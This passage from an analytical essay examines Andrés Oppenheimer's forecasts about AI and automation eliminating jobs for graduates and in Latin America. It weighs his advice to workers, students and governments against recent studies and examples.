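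The first point is a useful correction to the idea that every young person is in danger. The second compares ordinary turnover with the disappearance of jobs. Most of the 20 million leave jobs that still exist somewhere and can apply for similar ones, whereas the 2.6 million jobs would no longer exist. Over five years, those losses would total about 7.5 percent of the labour force, enough to nearly triple an unemployment rate of 4 percent if nobody affected found other work. Many would find work, but the shock would still be far bigger than six weeks of ordinary turnover, which is how the article describes a year's losses.

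ITIF also argues that unemployed graduates will keep spending money from their families, savings or the government, so companies will need more workers to serve them and will train beginners if they can't find anyone else. But parents who support a grown-up child have less to spend on themselves, and the graduate would have spent more with a salary. The argument works better with the productivity gains the article mentions later, because those do make the country richer. Even then, companies could meet some of the extra demand with more AI.

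The article's author won a ten-year bet that in June 2025 US unemployment would be below 7.5 percent and more than 60 percent of adults would be in the labour force. He has now offered to bet against Senator Mark Warner, who predicted that unemployment among recent graduates would reach 30 or 35 percent before 2028. Warner also put the current rate at 9 percent, which was far too high. Winning these bets would be evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but it would barely test Oppenheimer's more modest claim that AI hurts beginners more than veterans, since total employment can stay high while fewer graduates find professional work.

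### Why he expects Latin America to suffer more

Oppenheimer was worried about Latin America before he began to doubt his optimism. In 2019 he told Americas Quarterly that automation would hurt Mexico and other countries in the region much more than some richer nations. Only a handful of presidents knew what he was talking about when he raised the subject. Mauricio Macri, then president of Argentina, had been pleased about a $20 million investment in a new brewery until he learned that it would employ 22 people, which Oppenheimer said was the equivalent of an empanada delivery shop.

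The magazine supported his warning with figures for 2018. Mexico had 36 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers and China had 97, while Argentina and Brazil had less than a third of China's rate. These figures seem to contradict his warning, because a country with few robots has lost few jobs to them. Oppenheimer himself expected bank branches to disappear more slowly in Latin America than in the United States or Europe, where more people use banks.

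His argument makes more sense for work that the region sells abroad. Mexican factories compete with factories in China, and if the Chinese ones automate first and become cheaper, Mexican workers can lose their jobs even if no robots arrive in Mexico. Slow adoption can therefore ruin an exporter, even though it protects waiters and local bank clerks.

He updated the argument in *The AI revolution is leaving Latin America behind*, an undated column that the *Miami Herald*'s article numbering places after the one about graduates. It draws on a study for the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. The region accounts for 6.3 percent of the world's output but only 1.6 percent of its AI investment. It invests $2.6 billion a year in AI, compared with $78 billion in the United States and $3.6 billion in the Middle East and Africa combined. Investment fell between 2019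 and 2023 in Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Peru. If the region "keeps sleepwalking", Oppenheimer wrote, it will face "massive job losses", slower growth and a new wave of migration.

Luis von Ahn, the Guatemalan-born founder of the language-learning company Duolingo, gave him the most specific forecast. Some Latin American countries are investing in call centres, which von Ahn considers a waste of time because they "are likely to vanish within five years." Call centres are vulnerable in the same way as export factories, because a bank in Texas can replace its agents abroad with software, whatever their country has invested in AI. So raising the region's 1.6 percent share would not save those agents, though it might create other jobs. Raúl Katz of Columbia University, who co-wrote the study, was more concerned about companies falling behind because they don't use AI in billing, logistics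 and distribution. More than 95 percent of the region's companies are small or medium-sized, and they lack the money or the skilled staff to adopt AI.

Research from 2026 is less alarming so far. *Voices of change* (2026) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, business leaders, unions and business associations in Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Costa Rica. The researchers chose sectors where AI should have large effects, including call centres, graphic design, journalism and software. They found higher expectations of output and more intense work, but no clear evidence of mass job losses. Even in these sectors, AI more often complemented workers or changed their tasks than replaced them. The researchers agree with Katz that smaller firms struggle to adopt AI.

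Sixty interviews can't measure employment, and they are likely to miss contracts that foreign clients quietly moved to software. They are evidence against the idea that call centres were already collapsing in early 2026, though von Ahn's five-year prediction has several years left to run. The region may also have less to lose than Oppenheimer fears. Levy Yeyati had drawn that conclusion from an IMF report by 2024, in *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, while warning that the region was poorly prepared. The ILO's finding that poorer countries have fewer jobs exposed to generative AI fits this view, but a city that depends on call centres could still lose many jobs even if average exposure is low.

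Oppenheimer's most recent known article on the region is more hopeful. He wrote *Can Latin America Become a Data Center Powerhouse?*, published on 7 October 2026, for AS/COA, the organisation behind Americas Quarterly. The current boom offers "major opportunities", according to its introductory line, provided that the region invests in education and worker training. Data centres are the closest AI equivalent to Ford's roads and bridges. Building them takes a lot of labour, but once running they need few staff for their cost, rather like Macri's brewery. Oppenheimer also has a book about Latin America's future on the way, according to *Andrés Oppenheimer*, his author page at Americas Quarterly. His latest known answer on whether technology creates more jobs than it destroys dates from May 2025, when he said he was not so sure.

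## What he advises workers, students and governments to do

Oppenheimer advised people to prepare for losing their jobs long before he began to doubt that technology would create enough new ones. "We all need a plan B," he told Americas Quarterly in 2019, referring to people in other kinds of work as well as factory workers.

### From a plan B to AI skills

In the book, having a plan B means studying throughout life, retraining and moving towards work that machines do badly. In an epilogue, Oppenheimer lists ten jobs he considers safe from robots. Cipolla, in *"Sálvese quien pueda", the book about the future of work*, names programming, education and content creation as the fields he expects to benefit most. Oppenheimer also thinks machines will never take creativity away from people, and that robots will need specialists to maintain them. In his chapter on medicine, he adds psychiatrists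 and psychologists, whom nearly every study ranks among the hardest workers to replace, according to the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica.

The reviewer in the New York Journal of Books was puzzled to find Zumba trainers among the growing professions, next to robot technicians. Oppenheimer reasons that automation will shorten working hours and that people will spend the extra time on exercise, concerts and travel. Other people have to provide these services, though his reasoning holds only for customers who keep their income.

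Some of these recommendations have aged badly. The Stanford payroll study found young workers falling behind in programming, among other occupations. Manual trades may not be a safe alternative either. Fair Observer's *How to Talk to Young People About AI* says that some educators began steering young people towards blue-collar jobs, but that within a year it looked as if robots running on generative AI would do that work too. That is still a prediction, unlike the payroll finding.

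By late 2023 Oppenheimer was himself cautious about such lists. He told a thousand young people at the Guadalajara book fair that jobs in health, nutrition, fitness and wellbeing would survive because people are living longer, and that teachers would survive as life coaches. But he also told them to be skeptical of his ranking of future jobs and to follow a passion if they had one, because they would spend much of their lives at work and it should make them happy, according to the Universidad de Guadalajara's *De nada sirve que trabajemos toda la vida* (2023).

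Much of the talk was about coping with disappointment. He warned his listeners that they might not find a job right after graduating, and that more and more work would be part-time or freelance. He told them not to let failures depress them. He described daily happiness classes in India, where students learn about the real setbacks of famous people. He also recommended "realistic optimism" and cited studies in which optimists live six years longer than pessimists. Some people may be optimistic because they are healthy, so this finding is a poor reason to cultivate optimism. Learning to tolerate failure is more useful, because anyone competing for scarce first jobs will get rejections that have little to do with ability.

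Interest may be about as good a guide to choosing a career as a ranking of safe occupations, though "follow a passion" is odd advice from someone who had written a book about which occupations are at risk. Such rankings can become outdated (programming looked safe in 2018), and people who enjoy a subject are more likely to keep studying it. Following a passion doesn't guarantee an income, however. The book expects most musicians to become small entrepreneurs who act as their own agents, promoters and accountants.

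In the May 2025 column about his doubts, Oppenheimer gave more conventional advice. He called a college degree, or better still a graduate degree, "more important than ever". He also wanted high schools and colleges to teach students to use AI as a tool in their careers, "not just as an enhanced Google search engine". He thought this would help graduates get jobs that, until recently, employers had reserved for people with two or three years of experience.

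He had been gloomier about universities in the book, where he warned that traditional degrees could become irrelevant because most technical knowledge is out of date by the time students graduate. A degree can still be worth having if employers treat it as a sign of ability and care little about what the student learned. In the column, he relies on the lower unemployment of graduates as a whole rather than on this argument.

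In the column, Oppenheimer also reports that Acemoglu tells his students to build very specialised skills, so that they become "a potential partner for AI, not a target", and to stay flexible because their work will change with the technology. Oppenheimer seems to agree about specialising, since he wants schools to teach AI "in addition to specialized skills".

A July commentary in Fortune (2026) advises against becoming more specialised, because nobody knows when a specialty will disappear. Its author's best hires had mastered more than one field. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Acemoglu recommends flexibility to deal with the same risk. The choice of specialty also matters. An accountant who prepares only one kind of tax return is easy to replace, while one who knows farm finances can take on different work for the same clients.

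### A new accounting graduate

Accounting is a difficult case for this advice. González and Ríos (2019), in *¿Qué trabajos desaparecerán y cuáles permanecerán con la tecnología?*, list auditors among the occupations that the book gives a 99 percent probability of automation, but Acemoglu doesn't expect experienced accountants to lose their jobs within ten years. Both could be right for a new graduate, because the profession may survive while software takes over the checking and calculation that beginners do.

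She can follow much of the advice on her own. She can finish her degree, choose a specialism and learn to use AI for real work, such as having it go through a client's invoices and then checking the ones it flags, instead of just asking it what a tax rule says. She can also choose her employers carefully. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry-level Jobs* (2026), about young people in consulting and finance, suggests looking for companies going against the hiring trend. Her plan B might be an accounting firm's legal department, since the big accounting firms were already moving into legal services when Oppenheimer wrote the book. They often undercut law firms by charging a fixed price instead of an hourly rate.

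But a beginner can't become excellent at her specialism without real clients and a senior colleague who corrects her mistakes. Routine work used to help pay for this training. Suppose, with invented numbers, she costs a firm $60,000 in her first year. If she does $50,000 worth of routine work, the net cost of training her is $10,000. If software does most of that work and she contributes only $20,000, the net cost rises to $40,000, and a competitor can hire her as soon as she becomes useful.

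Oppenheimer's hope that AI skills can stand in for two or three years of experience has the same weakness. They may do so where experience mainly means knowing the procedures, but they are less likely to replace judgement, which is often what employers want when they ask for experience.

In June 2026, 75 percent of tech job postings explicitly required AI fluency, up from 67 percent in March, according to Ma (2026), in *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch*. The share had risen by 178 percent in a year, so it must have been about 27 percent in June 2025. Oppenheimer's advice was therefore well timed, at least for the technology industry. But the figures don't show that beginners with AI skills get hired. When three quarters of postings require a skill, applicants need it to be considered, but it no longer sets them apart.

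The evidence on degrees and experience is mixed. In May 2026 a Fortune headline reported that recruiters were relying more on degrees and grades and favouring top colleges, which supports Oppenheimer's advice mainly for students at those colleges. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), an article from the Inter-American Development Bank, predicts that experience will become more valuable relative to formal education, because AI makes written knowledge easy to obtain while tacit knowledge becomes scarcer. The prediction comes from economic models, and the bank admits that it has no definitive causal proof. If the prediction is right, the accounting graduate most needs experience, which comes from the kind of job that AI threatens.

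Colleges may also struggle to teach what Oppenheimer wants. According to an April commentary in Fortune (2026), a course developer at a leading business school said that AI changes so quickly that courses soon go out of date, and that a growing number of students know far more about it than their teachers. This is an old problem. In 2019, González and Ríos, then students at Universidad Icesi in Colombia, surveyed students there about their preparation for work and concluded that the university needed to teach more about big data. Students now need to learn about AI as well.

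### If there are fewer jobs to go round

Good advice can't help everyone if employers hire fewer beginners in total. If 100 graduates apply for 60 jobs, any one of them can improve her chances by learning to use AI, but 40 will still be without a job if all 100 learn it. Oppenheimer's argument for AI skills has this problem, since graduates who take jobs meant for people with two or three years of experience will compete with people who have that experience.

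The best reply is that the number of jobs isn't fixed. A firm hires a beginner when she brings in more than she costs, so better training can lead it to create a job that would not otherwise exist. Graduates who retrain can also move into professions that are short of staff, and some will start their own businesses.

How well this reply works depends on what a beginner adds to a firm that already has AI. A senior accountant might serve ten clients with the help of AI, or thirteen with AI and a well-trained junior. The junior is worth hiring if the three extra clients bring in enough to cover her salary and training. If better software later lets the senior serve thirteen clients alone, the junior's AI skills will no longer justify her job unless the firm can find still more clients. So the advice is worth following for any one person, but its effect on total employment depends on growing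 demand, which students can't do much about.

### What he asks of governments

Oppenheimer at first asked governments only to discuss the problem. He ended his 2017 column in the Star Tribune by urging countries to "start a serious discussion" about what to do with displaced workers while economists were still arguing about the effects of automation. In a 2018 column about the G-20, a group of the world's largest economies, he again wanted displaced workers on the agenda. Few Latin American presidents had even begun to discuss the issue. One exception was Iván Duque, then president of Colombia, who wanted to fight technological unemployment by strengthening the country's cultural industries. His plan fits Oppenheimer's forecast that people with more free time will want more entertainment.

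Oppenheimer also suggests a basic income in return for community service. People with little schooling might spend five hours a week cleaning a park, while better-educated people might give maths lessons to a child who has fallen behind. Economists he cites say Latin American governments could afford this because their subsidies for electricity, water and transport cost more than a basic payment would.

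Ferdinando Regalia, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Oppenheimer he feared high administrative costs and a large bureaucracy. Oppenheimer replies in the book that the park keeper could certify the hours and the child's family or teacher could sign for the lessons. He admits that rich people might pay a family to sign for lessons they never gave, but points out that this would at least move some money to the poor. A payment that people have to earn is closer to a small public job than to a universal basic income. It would give people like Irma, the parking-garage cashier, an income and something to do, but five hours in a park would do little to prepare her for another career.

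His education reforms are meant to do more about careers, though no school can give the accounting graduate her first clients. Students would learn facts at home from robots or virtual-reality headsets and do their exercises at school with a teacher. He admired a public vocational school in Seoul where 455 students learn to build and maintain robots. Julio Frenk, then president of the University of Miami, agreed with him that universities would have to teach people of all ages. Lifelong learning depends on a change like that, since a displaced worker of 45 can't go back to a system designed for 20-year-olds.

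The Inter-American Development Bank's proposals deal with that problem more directly. It wants governments to expand apprenticeships and subsidise first jobs, because firms that train beginners also benefit the employers who hire them later. In the example above, a subsidy could cover part of the $40,000. The bank also wants workers to have portable records of their work in earlier jobs. It says training works better when employers help design it and trainees do real tasks, though it has supported some of the programmes it is judging.

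Oppenheimer wants Latin American governments to make AI their top priority and help every industry adopt it. Several technology entrepreneurs had told him that the region should stick to its strengths, such as food, energy and tourism. Luis von Ahn of Duolingo likewise recommended building AI applications for farming and tourism, because "humans will keep eating avocados". Raúl Katz, who co-wrote the United Nations study of the region's low AI investment, answered that even farmers need AI, for instance to measure soil moisture and work out how much fertiliser to use.

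Katz also makes the column's most practical proposal, which is for each country to invest in technology institutes that help small businesses adopt AI, as Germany and Japan do. He thinks the main obstacle is the companies' limited ability to use new technology, which more data centres won't fix. He also wants more people to finish university, since only 22 percent of Brazilians and Mexicans over 25 have a degree, compared with 52 percent of Americans.

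Such institutes could save small firms that would otherwise lose customers to better-equipped competitors. They could also reduce office jobs, because Katz wants companies to use AI in billing and logistics, where many clerks work. The Inter-American Development Bank adds that firms need experienced staff to fit AI into complicated work. A company that uses AI instead of hiring beginners may therefore find later improvements harder to make.

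The title *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* fits poorly with this advice. "Every man for himself" is what people shout when a ship is sinking, and it suggests that they can expect no organised help. The chapter titles repeat the phrase for each profession, and the one on teachers is a call for readers to educate themselves if they can. Yet Oppenheimer wants public payments, better schools and a plan from every government. At the end of the prologue, he hopes that the book will help people prepare "both as individuals and as nations".

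The title suits his advice to individuals, which is more detailed than most of what he asks of governments and which readers can start following on their own. It also suits much of Latin America as he described it, since a worker who loses her job in a country without a plan has little choice but to save herself.
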